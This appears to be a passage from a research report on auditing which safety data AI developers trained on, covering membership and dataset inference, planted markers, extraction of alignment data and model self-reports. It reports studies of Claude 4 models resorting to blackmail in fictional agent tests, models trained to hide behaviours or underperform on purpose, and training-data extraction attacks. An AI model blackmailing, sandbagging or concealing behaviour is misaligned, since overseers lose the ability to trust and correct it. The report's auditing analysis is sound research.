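A low value on any of these measures suggests membership. Loss alone produces many false positives because some text is easy for any model to predict. A stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" will have a low loss whether or not the developer trained on that exact answer. The zlib ratio partly corrects for this, since predictable text also compresses well, which makes the denominator smaller and raises the ratio. Min-K% leaves out the easy tokens. Other methods compare the loss with that of a reference model that hasn't seen the text.

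All of these methods need grey-box access because they use token probabilities for a text that the evaluator supplies. A few other methods need only the model's written output. One of them, Guided Instruction, gives the model the beginning of an example and checks how closely its continuation matches the rest. Papers in this field often use "black-box" for methods that require token probabilities, so a title can greatly understate the access a method needs.

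### Results for each stage of OLMo 2's training

Researchers can measure how well these methods work on models whose training data is public. The October 2026 benchmark *OLMo-Detect* tests them on OLMo 2, using nine kinds of text from pretraining, mid-training and post-training. Mid-training comes between the other two phases and uses smaller amounts of selected data.

For each kind of text, the researchers took non-members from the same source as the members, then chose members with similar word frequencies and lengths and, where measurable, similar quality and dates. They discarded a non-member if at least 20% of its 13-token sequences also appeared in the training data. As a check, they trained a classifier to separate members from non-members using only the words, without querying OLMo 2. Its AUC stayed within 0.02 of 0.5 for every kind of text, so the two groups were well matched.

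Eighteen methods were tested on chat versions of OLMo 2 with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The 15 that need no labeled examples had an average AUC of 0.58, and the best of them, the zlib ratio, averaged 0.68. The best of the three methods that learn from known members and non-members also reached 0.68, but it fell to 0.61 on kinds of text it hadn't learned from. The two prompt-based methods, which need only text and so could be used by an evaluator with black-box access, each averaged 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

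The next table gives the results for post-training data, averaged over the stronger methods (those with an overall AUC of at least 0.60).

| Data | Training step | AUC | Average copies of each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real conversations with a chatbot | SFT | 0.62 | 2.00 |
| Aya, instructions in many languages | SFT | 0.59 | 2.09 |
| Preference pairs based on WildChat | DPO | 0.50 | 1.13 |
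| CoT-GSM8K, school mathematics problems | RL | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| CoT-MATH, harder mathematics problems | RL | 0.74 | 1.50 |

Mathematics problems written for a dataset were by far the easiest to detect. Repetition doesn't explain this, because the stronger methods scored only 0.62 on ordinary web pages that appeared nine times in the training data. OLMo 2 was trained on GSM8K problems in mid-training, where the AUC was 0.88, as well as in reinforcement learning, where it was 0.90. The earlier exposure could account for much of the 0.90, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning leaves strong traces.

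None of the subsets consists of safety data, although OLMo 2's post-training included it. There are good reasons to expect safety examples to be harder to detect than chats. Developers commonly compute the loss in SFT on the answers only, so training doesn't directly teach the model to predict the prompts, which are usually the distinctive part of a safety example. The answer may be a refusal that resembles thousands of others. However, safety examples might be easier to detect because datasets such as WildJailbreak are purpose-built, like the mathematics problems. Extending the benchmark to OLMo 2's safety data would answer this question for at least one family of models.

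Larger models may not make the task much easier. The average AUC of the methods that need no labels rose from 0.56 at 1 billion parameters to 0.60 at 13 billion, but was only 0.61 at 32 billion.

The researchers also repeated the tests with members picked at random rather than matched to the non-members. The AUC changed by as much as 0.42, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. On mathematical web pages, it rose by 0.29 for a perplexity-based score and fell by 0.31 for the zlib ratio. A badly matched comparison can therefore create the appearance of membership or hide it.

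### A weak test with few members to find

A membership test that does better than guessing can still be nearly useless for identifying individual training examples. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 candidate prompts and the developer trained on 100 of them. The auditor's test detects 10% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, which is about what an AUC of 0.6 implies if member and non-member scores are normally distributed with equal variance. The test flags 10 of the 100 members and 495 of the 9,900 non-members, so only about 2% of the flagged prompts were in the training data.

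The likelihood ratio here is 10% / 5%, or 2, so a positive result roughly doubles a prior probability of 1%. If the developer had instead trained on half of the candidates, the same test would flag 500 members and 250 non-members, and two-thirds of the flags would be correct. This is one reason to test for a whole public dataset. A developer who used any of it probably used much of it, so its examples tend to be members or non-members together.

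False positives are also most common among non-members that closely resemble a member. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often mistake these near neighbors for members. They imagine an auditor presenting such a test in court and the accused company discrediting it by showing its error rate on near neighbors. They conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar examples that the model has memorized, but can't reliably identify which of them the developer used. This is a problem for auditing safety data because jailbreak prompts have many near neighbors, since people copy and adapt them and language models rewrite them in bulk.

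### Pooling weak signals

Dataset inference accepts that the score for any one example is unreliable and averages over many. The procedure of Maini and colleagues compares a suspect set, which the developer may have used, with a validation set of similar examples that the developer can't have seen:

1. Split both sets in half.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every example.
3. On the first halves, fit a linear model that learns which scores separate the suspect examples from the validation examples.
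4. Apply that model to the second halves and use a t-test to check whether the suspect examples look more like members on average.

The linear model matters because no single score worked on every kind of text. For example, a score based on replacing words with synonyms did well on philosophy papers but worse than guessing on medical abstracts.

A simplified calculation shows why pooling helps. If member and non-member scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, and their means are *d* standard deviations apart, then

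AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.62, the figure for WildChat, corresponds to *d* ≈ 0.43. The difference between the average scores of *n* members and *n* non-members has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. With 100 of each, the expected test statistic is

*z* = 0.43 / √(2/100) ≈ 3.1

Chance alone would produce a value that high only about once in a thousand tests. So a score that could barely sort individual examples would give strong evidence about the whole set. With an AUC of 0.52, the auditor would need nearly 4,000 examples of each kind to expect the same *z*, and with an AUC of 0.50, as for OLMo 2's preference data, no number of examples would be enough.

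The calculation also assumes that the examples are independent. WildJailbreak would violate this assumption because it pairs several disguised versions of some requests with the same refusal. An auditor should therefore use at most one version of each request.

Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models and 20 parts of the Pile, the public collection of text used to pretrain them. With 1,000 examples from each set, it correctly identified the training data in all 20 parts on the 12-billion-parameter model, and about 100 examples were enough for more than half of them. It never gave a positive result when the model had seen neither set. Their threshold of *p* < 0.1 is stricter than it sounds, because each result combines ten t-tests by a rule under which ten *p*-values of 0.01 combine to about 0.10. The tests on unseen data used smaller sets than the main tests, which would also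 have made a false positive from a slight mismatch between the sets less likely.

### The shortage of matched non-members

Pooling makes any difference between the two sets easier to detect, whatever its cause. Maini and colleagues demonstrated this with WikiMIA, a benchmark whose members are older Wikipedia articles and whose non-members are articles written after the models' training. They replaced the older articles with Wikipedia text held out from the Pile, so that neither set contained any training data. Min-K% still separated the two sets with an AUC of about 0.7. By the formula above, pooling 100 articles from each set would give a *z* of about 5.2, which would look like overwhelming evidence that the models had trained on the held-out text, although they had not. When Maini and colleagues compared training and held-out articles from the same period, the AUC was close to 0.5.

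In the Pile experiments, held-out data from the same sources as the training data was already available. An outsider studying secret safety data has neither the developer's examples nor unused ones from the same annotators, models and filters, so they can't run dataset inference.

Public safety datasets are more promising, though an auditor would still need new examples similar to those in the dataset. For WildJailbreak, the auditor could apply the published rewriting method to new harmful requests, but would need the same versions of the models that wrote the originals to reproduce their style. The disguised prompts that Jiang and colleagues left out of their own training runs would be excellent non-members for the resulting models, but the auditor would have to know which prompts were left out.

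The randomly divided AILuminate prompts from MLCommons come closer to meeting the requirements. An auditor with access to token probabilities could use the confidential prompts as matched non-members. But AILuminate supplies prompts without a developer's answers, and SFT often trains only on answers. The test might then measure the prompts, where training left the least trace.

Two 2025 papers try to infer dataset use without token probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) splits the suspected dataset in two, fine-tunes the model on one part, and compares its output on the other part before and after fine-tuning. The output changes more if the model had already trained on the data. An outsider can try this only if the weights are public or the provider sells fine-tuning. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a method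 for models that return only text, but excludes cases where the developer trained on less than half of the dataset. Developers often sample from large public collections, so this exclusion could matter a good deal for safety data.

### Preference data

Preference pairs have a structure that ordinary scores ignore. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed a test for them that compares the trained model π with a reference model, usually the same model just before preference training. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*₁ and a rejected answer *y*₂, the score is

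Δ = π(*y*₁|*x*) / π_ref(*y*₁|*x*) − π(*y*₂|*x*) / π_ref(*y*₂|*x*)

A high value means preference training raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, as expected if the pair was in the data.

The test's success depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the AUC for Mistral-7B was 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 after PPO, a form of reinforcement learning. PPO uses the pairs only to train a separate reward model, which then scores the main model's own answers, so the main model never trains on the pairs themselves, as it does in DPO. The PPO result is also rough evidence that the member and non-member pairs did not differ noticeably in style, because if they had, the test would probably have separated them after PPO too.

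The task also mattered. On pairs of film reviews where the more positive one was preferred, the AUC after DPO was only 0.56. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the task being easy. Mistral-7B learned to tell preferred from rejected reviews with over 90% accuracy after training on a fifth of the data, so it could learn the task without memorizing particular pairs. Many safety pairs may be similarly easy, since after SFT a model can often tell a refusal from a harmful answer.

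These results are harder to reconcile with the AUC of 0.50 for preference data in *OLMo-Detect*, where OLMo 2 had also gone through DPO. One likely reason is that none of the methods tested there used the pair structure or the model's earlier version. The Allen Institute publishes the pre-DPO version of OLMo 2, so researchers could apply the newer score to OLMo 2. For a closed model, an outsider has neither token probabilities for supplied answers nor the earlier version. A related model can sometimes replace the earlier version as the reference. Using a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to test the 7-billion one still gave an AUC of 0.88 on the Stack Exchange pairs. But Feng and colleagues leave a method for closed models to future work.

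### Recent results on fine-tuned models

Detection can be far more accurate soon after a developer fine-tunes a model on a small dataset. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at the places in a text where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong. At each place, they subtract the base model's log-probability for the correct token from the fine-tuned model's. The text's score is *P* / *N*, where *P* is the sum of the increases and *N* is the sum of the sizes of the decreases.

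The reason to focus on errors is that each training step pushes the model toward the correct token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is small where the model already predicts well, so members look much like non-members there. When the model predicts badly, a member gets a strong push that a non-member doesn't, which can leave a trace even if the model still guesses wrong.

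The next table shows how many training examples the method detected after the researchers fine-tuned three models on short news passages, either by changing all the weights or by training a LoRA adapter.

| Model | All weights, 1% false positives | LoRA, 1% false positives | All weights, 0.1% false positives | LoRA, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
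| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% | 98.1% | 4.3% |

In the earlier example with 100 members among 10,000 candidates, the fully fine-tuned Llama 2 would yield about 98 correct flags and 10 false ones at the lower false positive rate, while the LoRA version would yield about 4 correct flags and also 10 false ones. An outsider usually doesn't know whether the developer used full fine-tuning or LoRA, and so can't tell whether a negative result is evidence that the data wasn't used.

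*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much better a model predicts a suspected example when similar text is placed before it. A model that has already learned the example should improve less. The method reached an AUC of 0.942 on a dataset of medical conversations. The paper describes its setting as black-box, but the method requires a log-probability for every token. It also assumes that the examples weren't in the pretraining data, which is doubtful for public jailbreak prompts because they may appear on many web pages.

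Both studies tested models whose last training was on the dataset in question. In the main experiments by Ilić and colleagues, GPT-2 trained on only 10,000 passages for three epochs. A chat model's safety examples may sit among millions of others, and DPO and reinforcement learning often follow. Comparing a chat model with its base model measures the combined effect of all that training. Once a model has learned to refuse, the probability of most refusals rises, including ones it never trained on, so the auditor would again need matched refusals from outside the data to know how large a rise is normal. Another difficulty is that many refusals are short. When Ilić and colleagues examined the method's mistakes on GPT-2 XL, the non-members it wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members.

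### The argument that tests cannot bound false accusations

Zhang and colleagues argue that even an accurate membership test can't prove, to the standard a court might want, that a developer trained a commercial model on a particular text. To show that a false accusation is unlikely, the accuser must know how often the test would be positive for models trained without the text. Nobody outside the developer can train such models, and retraining a large one would be too expensive even for someone who had all the data.

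Researchers therefore estimate the false positive rate in other ways, and Zhang and colleagues object to each. Many researchers apply the test to other texts that can't have been in the training data, such as articles published after the model was trained. These texts may differ from *x* in date and style, but even if they didn't, the test's error rate on them wouldn't show how often it would flag *x* if the model were trained without it. Suppose a model trained without *x* has a loss of either 0 or 1 on *x*, with equal probability, and always has a loss of 1 on the comparison texts. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would never flag the comparison texts, but it would wrongly flag *x* half the time. The example is artificial, but repeated training runs by Chang and colleagues showed that chance does affect results on individual prompts.

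Another approach compares texts from just before and just after the end of data collection. This reduces differences in style, but it works only for sources that regularly produce new texts. The developer may also have collected a source months before the end of data collection, in which case none of the suspected texts would be members, even if the developer had trained on older texts from that source.

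Dataset inference often compares a published text with unpublished versions, such as an author's earlier drafts. Zhang and colleagues reply that publication changes the rest of the training data. They imagine that J. K. Rowling chose Harry Potter's name at random and could just as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. If a developer removes the Harry Potter books from its data but keeps reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages, the model will still predict the published text better than a version with the other name. The test will then wrongly indicate that the model trained on the books.

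The same could happen with safety data. Once a dataset of attacks is public, people quote it, translate it and generate new examples from it. A model trained only on those derivatives might still predict the published prompts better than unpublished ones. An auditor would then be wrong to accuse the developer of copying the dataset, but right to warn that the prompts no longer make a fair test of the model.

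The argument is convincing about proof, but it doesn't rule out weaker conclusions. An auditor who is only updating a probability doesn't need a guaranteed limit on the false positive rate and can use a rough estimate from open models such as OLMo 2. That estimate depends on the commercial model behaving similarly, so the auditor should allow for a wider range of plausible likelihood ratios.

### Planted markers

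A dataset's publisher can avoid the problem by adding something random before release. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the publisher pick a marker, such as a nine-digit number, uniformly at random from a set of possibilities and put it in the data. Later, the publisher ranks all the possibilities by the model's loss on each. If the true marker is among the *k* lowest, the publisher concludes that the developer used the data.

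The false positive rate can't exceed *k* divided by the number of candidate markers. If the model never trained on the true marker and nothing else in its data depended on it, the model is independent of the publisher's choice. The true marker was equally likely to be any of the candidates, and at most *k* of them can occupy the lowest *k* places. For example, a publisher could limit the false positive rate to 1% by comparing the true marker with 999 random alternatives and accepting a place among the ten lowest. The unused candidates serve as the comparison, so the test needs no retraining or matched non-members.

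This limits false accusations but doesn't guarantee detection. A model may not memorize a number that appears only once in its training data, and a developer who cleans the data may delete it. In a safety dataset, the marker would probably have to go in the answers, since SFT may not train on the prompts. But few developers would want a model that adds random numbers to its refusals.

Watermarking hides the random choice in ordinary wording. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the model that writes the dataset uses words from one list slightly more often than it otherwise would. A model trained on enough of this text also starts to use those words slightly more often. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected this effect with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. A single safety dataset may make up much less than 5% of the training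 text, as CoCoNot did in the Olmo 3 recipe.

Neither technique helps with datasets already published without a marker, or with examples a company writes for itself. Zhang and colleagues also accept as proof long passages of training text that a model reproduces word for word, and the publisher doesn't have to prepare anything for this.

### The order of a dataset

The order of examples in some existing datasets is an accidental marker. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fact that this order is arbitrary if the dataset's creator shuffled the examples. A model that never saw the file would assign the published order a higher probability than other orders only by chance. Training on the whole file may raise that probability, because the model may memorize which example follows which.

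The simplest version of the test joins all the examples into one text and compares its probability with that of *m* random reorderings:

*p* = (1 + number of reorderings with a higher probability than the original) / (*m* + 1)

With 99 reorderings, *p* can't go below 0.01, and each extra reordering requires another pass over the whole dataset. Oren and colleagues therefore split the dataset into blocks, compare each block's original order with the average of several reorderings, and combine the differences in a t-test.

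They checked the test by pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with known benchmarks. The test detected every benchmark that appeared at least ten times, with *p*-values of about 10⁻¹¹ or lower. It missed all three that appeared once, and became reliable at about four copies. When they applied it to eight benchmarks on LLaMA 2, Mistral 7B, Pythia and GPT-2 XL, the clearest positive result was for Mistral on a set of school science questions (*p* = 0.001). They treat even that result as borderline because they ran so many tests.

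None of those benchmarks concerned safety, and the test would be harder to use on safety benchmarks. The evaluator needs token probabilities for long stretches of supplied text. Safety prompts are often sorted by type of harm, and any model may assign a higher probability to a sorted list than to a shuffled one, which would produce false positives. Oren and colleagues ask dataset creators to shuffle their examples before release and to say that they did, which would take almost no effort for a safety benchmark. But developers usually shuffle examples again for SFT and train on each one separately. The test could therefore detect a benchmark that entered pretraining as a complete file, but would probably miss one that a developer deliberately used to teach refusals.

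## Training data that models reproduce or describe

A model's output can reveal training data the auditor has never seen, which membership and dataset inference cannot do. The model may repeat part of the data or describe what it learned from it. This evidence is more direct than a refusal rate, but models also invent plausible text, so the auditor needs a way to distinguish copied text from invented text.

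### Samples that match fine-tuning examples

In post-training, a chat model learns a format in which special markers show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a model given only the opening of this format would produce text like its post-training data, because the markers appear only in that data. Since the prompt contains no question, the model writes both the question and the answer.

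Barbero and colleagues drew a million samples from the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and searched the 939,344 examples in its SFT data for the closest match to each sample. They used an embedding model to turn each text into a vector of length 1, then measured how close two texts were in meaning by the dot product of their vectors, which is 1 for identical texts. They counted a sample as memorized if its closest match scored above 0.95, a threshold they chose by reading examples.

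They plot the scores as a histogram but don't state what share of the samples passed. They estimate that comparing texts character by character would undercount the matches at least tenfold. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its solution but changed the four wrong answer options. The two texts scored 0.986 when compared by meaning but 0.699 when compared by characters, below the usual cutoff of 0.9.

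The tenfold figure depends on what counts as a copy. Another pair above the threshold consists of two word problems about a girl's height. She is 55 inches tall and has a sister in the training example, but is 54 inches tall and has a brother in the model's version. A model that had learned how such problems usually go might write the second without having memorized the first. Jailbreak prompts also have many close variants, so the same doubt would apply to them. Comparing the samples with held-out examples from the same sources would show how often such close matches arise by chance. A near copy is almost as useful as an exact one to an evaluator who only wants to know what kinds of examples the data contained.

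Barbero and colleagues also tested whether the output could replace the original data. They filtered the samples with another model and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 of them. On seven of eight benchmarks, the resulting model scored within five percentage points of one fine-tuned on the real data, and on three of those it scored higher. On the eighth, which measures instruction following, it scored 50.3%, compared with 66.2% for the model fine-tuned on the real data. The output is useful for training, but this is weak evidence of copying, since a student model can also learn a great deal from answers its teacher did not copy.

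The samples included prompts, which is surprising because SFT usually computes the loss on the answers only. Barbero and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. If *Q* is the prompt, *A* the answer and η the learning rate, one training step on the answer changes the log-probability of the prompt by about

η ∇log P(*A* | *Q*) · ∇log P(*Q*)

where both gradients are taken over the model's weights. If they point partly in the same direction, learning the answer also makes the prompt more probable. Earlier exposure probably contributed as well, because the model reproduced examples more readily when its pretraining or mid-training data contained similar ones.

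Models can also reproduce prompts from reinforcement learning. Barbero and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, and found some of the training questions word for word. This matters because prompts may be the only written safety data from reinforcement learning. But mathematics may be a favorable case, as it was in *OLMo-Detect*.

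### Whether safety examples were among the matches

OLMo 2's fine-tuning data includes safety examples, but Barbero and colleagues print none among the matches that score above the threshold. Those matches are mathematics problems and other short exercises, and they don't count matches by type. The one printed training example that resembles a jailbreak asks for an explicit story and tells the model to leave out any refusal. It was the closest match to a harmless question about a film, with a score of only 0.80. The benchmarks in the retraining experiment don't measure refusal, so they can't show whether the model's output preserved its safety training.

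If the data kept the 110,800 safety examples in Tülu 3's SFT collection, they would make up about 12% of the data. A million samples in the same proportions would include more than 100,000 on safety topics. But the model may not generate topics in proportion, and a few printed examples are weak evidence about a million samples. Anyone with the samples could check whether they reproduce the safety data by searching for matches with WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot. A stock refusal alone wouldn't produce a false match, because the comparison covers both the question and the answer.

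### From open models to closed ones

The method doesn't carry over directly to closed models, because a commercial service adds the markers itself, whereas someone who runs an open-weight model controls every token it receives. Barbero and colleagues think a user might be able to imitate the markers, but they tested only open models.

An evaluator who got past this obstacle would still need something to compare the output with. When given the opening of its chat format, Qwen2.5-7B writes convincing questions about programming and mathematics, but Alibaba hasn't published the data that would show which of them are copies. Public safety datasets could partly substitute for that data. A match wouldn't prove that the developer had used the dataset, because a model can pick up training text, as well as refusals, from a teacher model.

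In an earlier study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) made the ChatGPT model of the time stop behaving like an assistant and emit ordinary internet text. They didn't have its training data, so they compared the output with nine terabytes of web text and counted exact matches of at least 50 tokens. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 training examples, mostly pretraining text. This check can't identify a company's private safety examples because it works only for text that is also on the web.

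The attack by Nasr and colleagues worked on no other commercial model they tried, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. Older methods now recover very little from chat models. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports that earlier techniques produced exact matches in at most about 1.4% of attempts on open chat models, while a new one that involves fine-tuning the model produced them in 2.8% to 6.0%. But commercial models still memorize long texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes recovering two whole novels almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers started from the opening of each book and checked the output against a published copy, but an outsider has no opening text or published copy to use for private safety data.

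### The document on Claude's character

In one case, users recovered private post-training material from a commercial model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a user named Richard Weiss asked it for its system prompt. Some replies included a section called "soul_overview", and Weiss eventually reconstructed a text of about 14,000 tokens on Claude's values and conduct.

Models often invent such sections, so Weiss checked whether this one stayed the same across replies. In a post that Willison quotes in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (2025), Weiss describes regenerating the reply ten times, with one dropped parenthetical as the only change. This repetition is weaker evidence of memorization than it seems, because each new reply starts from the same conversation, and if the sampling settings allow little randomness, a model will repeat an invention as consistently as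 a memorized text.

Agreement between separate conversations is harder to explain as invention, because different people using different prompts would be very unlikely to get the same long invented passage. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) reports that Weiss compared the output of several instances of Claude. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* reports that Reddit users also obtained passages with identical wording.

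Even so, a hidden system prompt would produce the same agreement. Weiss argued that the text was "too lossy" for the model to have been reading it from the conversation. The text's length is also evidence against a system prompt. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) puts the document that Anthropic later published at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of Opus 4.5's published system prompt. By that comparison, the prompt was about a quarter as long as Weiss's reconstruction.

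About a week after the release, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. Askell added that the users' versions weren't always accurate but most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document". This is unusually good confirmation of an outsider's inference, though Askell didn't say which passages were wrong.

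In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), whose opening closely matches the reconstruction. Both say that Anthropic "occupies a peculiar position in the AI landscape", and both call its strategy a "calculated bet" in a sentence that ends with the same reference to the company's core views. But the reconstruction gives the company's mission as developing AI that is "safe, beneficial, and understandable", while the constitution refers to a safe transition through transformative AI. The reconstruction also attributes unsafe behavior to "explicitly or subtly wrong values", where the constitution has "overtly or subtly harmful values".

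These differences don't measure the reconstruction's accuracy. Askell had said in December that the document was still changing, so Anthropic may have rewritten the passages. Only the version used to train Opus 4.5 would show which differences were errors.

### What the document reveals about safety data

The document describes what Anthropic wanted from Claude, not the examples used to train it. For instance, the reconstruction warns against prompt injection and tells Claude to be skeptical of permissions claimed in automated pipelines. A reader can infer that Anthropic's training addressed these subjects, but not which attacks it included or how many.

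The two are closely connected, however. Anthropic's announcement *Claude's new constitution* says that Claude uses the constitution to write training data, including documents about it, conversations, suitable responses and rankings of responses. The same ideas and phrases would therefore appear many times in training. That probably explains why Opus 4.5 could reproduce this text so well, and it suggests that a refusal example seen once or twice would be much harder to recover.

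*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a later account by Anthropic's researchers, examines why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests that gave them an agent's role and access to email. It concludes that the main cause was a gap in the safety data, the vast majority of which was ordinary chats without software tools. An outsider who inferred such a gap from the failures would have been right, though only Anthropic could test the explanation by changing the data.

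The same account offers a rare chance to check the opposite inference, that a model behaves well on a test because it was trained on it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on them. An evaluator who noticed the contrast between Sonnet 4.5's behavior on the test and elsewhere could reasonably have suspected that it had been exposed to the test.

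Publication has made the constitution less useful as evidence about later models. Anyone may now copy it, so another company's model could learn passages from pretraining data. Weiss's reconstruction was informative partly because the text wasn't yet public.

### Models that describe their own training

A model may also describe its training without reproducing any of it. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that models fine-tuned toward a behavior could name it, although the training data never described it and the question included no examples. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. In one, the model learned to steer a conversation to get the user to say a particular word. The table shows how often the answers correctly described the trained behavior,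 first with LoRA adapters on every layer and then with a minimal adapter on one layer.

| Trained behavior | Typical question | Adapters on all layers | One minimal adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | Does the model prefer risk or safety? | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Is its code secure? | 82% | 85% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Which word should the user say? | 72% | 66% |
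| Getting the user to say "spring" | Which word should the user say? | 68% | 56% |

Many of the questions offered only a few possible answers, so the evaluator already had to suspect the behavior. A model can also answer correctly without any knowledge of its training. A model trained to pick risky gambles may answer "risk" to questions about itself because training made it favor risk everywhere. This explanation fits well with the finding that adding a single fixed vector to the model's activations, with no fine-tuning, produced nearly the same answers. The effect was specific, since vectors from the gambling experiment produced matching answers about insecure code only 18% to 22% of the time.

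*Looking Inward* (2024) used a better test of self-knowledge. It trained models to predict their own behavior and compared them with other models trained on the same data. Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other models did, and it adjusted its predictions after further training changed that behavior. Imitation of the training data can't easily explain this advantage. But the experiment only tested predictions of behavior, and a model might make those accurately without being able to say what examples it was trained on.

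### How often self-reports are wrong

Simply asking a model what it learned works poorly when the behavior is more varied or appears only under certain conditions. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes to show known behaviors, then asked them general questions about anything unusual in how they behaved. Fewer than 10% of the answers named the behavior at every size. The researchers then trained an extra LoRA adapter on many such models to make them report what they had learned. On behaviors the adapter had not been trained to report, accuracy ranged from 37.7% for the smallest model to 77.3% for the largest.

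They also tested the adapter on 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a troubling behavior. An AI agent using the adapter identified the behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool, though the agent was allowed ten guesses per model.

In an experiment that comes close to safety data, Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to comply with harmful requests written in cipher, then asked the models what had changed. The loss of refusal appeared in an automated summary of the adapter's reports in 57.8% of runs, but a cipher never came up in the reports. They think this is because the cipher names appeared only in users' messages, which the models hadn't learned to produce. If so, because the disguise is in the prompt, self-reports may omit it, even though it is the part of a safety example that interests an evaluator most.

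False reports are common. When Shenoy and colleagues tested two models trained to underperform on purpose, 33.0% of the adapter's reports mentioned this behavior, compared with 15.8% for similar models without it. One report of the behavior therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which would raise the probability that a model has it from 0.4 to 0.58.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found larger failures when they applied the same kind of adapter to eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, including one with no hidden behavior. Overall, 59% of the responses confidently described a wrong behavior. For two of the models, at least 99% did, so repeating the question would have made a false description look well supported. This is another reason to be cautious about treating consistent answers as evidence.

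Their own adapter, built separately for each model from that model's training data, reduced such inventions to 29% of responses. But its reports might merely repeat that data. To test this, they built adapters for five stages of a model learning to switch into French when it saw a trigger. The training data was the same throughout, so adapters that merely repeated it should have reported the behavior correctly from the start. Instead, the reports were correct on at most 8% of questions while the model had barely learned the behavior, and on more than 50% once it had mostly learned it. This is good evidence that the reports depend on what the model has learned, though it comes from only one behavior in one model.

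A model's description of its own behavior can be accurate and still mislead an evaluator about its training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained one model on recipes, about 30% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave dangerous advice on other subjects too. If it reported a general tendency to give harmful advice, the report would be accurate, but an evaluator might wrongly infer that the training data covered many kinds of harm.

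Both kinds of adapter require access to the weights. An evaluator with black-box access can only question the model about its training, and a commercial model's answers may come from text about chatbots in its training data. An answer that the developer trained the model to resist role-play attacks is weak evidence, because a model could produce it without any such training. One control is to ask the same question about made-up attack families in many separate conversations. If the model answers yes about those just as often, a yes about role-play has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

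## What auditors and regulators can use

Some laws require developers to disclose information about a model's training data or let officials demand it, so regulators don't always have to infer it from the model's behavior. But none of the laws described here explicitly requires a developer to publish its safety examples or say which attack families those examples cover. Behavioral evidence can help where the laws don't require disclosure, as long as it is strong enough for the decision that auditors or regulators have to make.

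### What developers must disclose

| Rule | Who receives the information | Does it cover safety training data? |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | The public | Yes, but grouped with all other training data |
| EU technical documentation | The regulator, on request | Yes, in most detail for the most capable models |
| EU information requests and evaluations | The European Commission and its experts | Possibly, if the Commission needs it to assess compliance |
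| California AB 2013 | The public | Yes, in a high-level summary |
| California SB 53 | The public and a state agency | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The public and a state office | No, though the office could add requirements |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The auditor, with a redacted report for the public | Not by name, but the auditor may need to see it |

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. But providers don't have to disclose the mix of sources, and they report the total amount of training text only as one of three broad ranges. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra may therefore meet the template's requirements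 for safety data, even though it mentions safety in one word.

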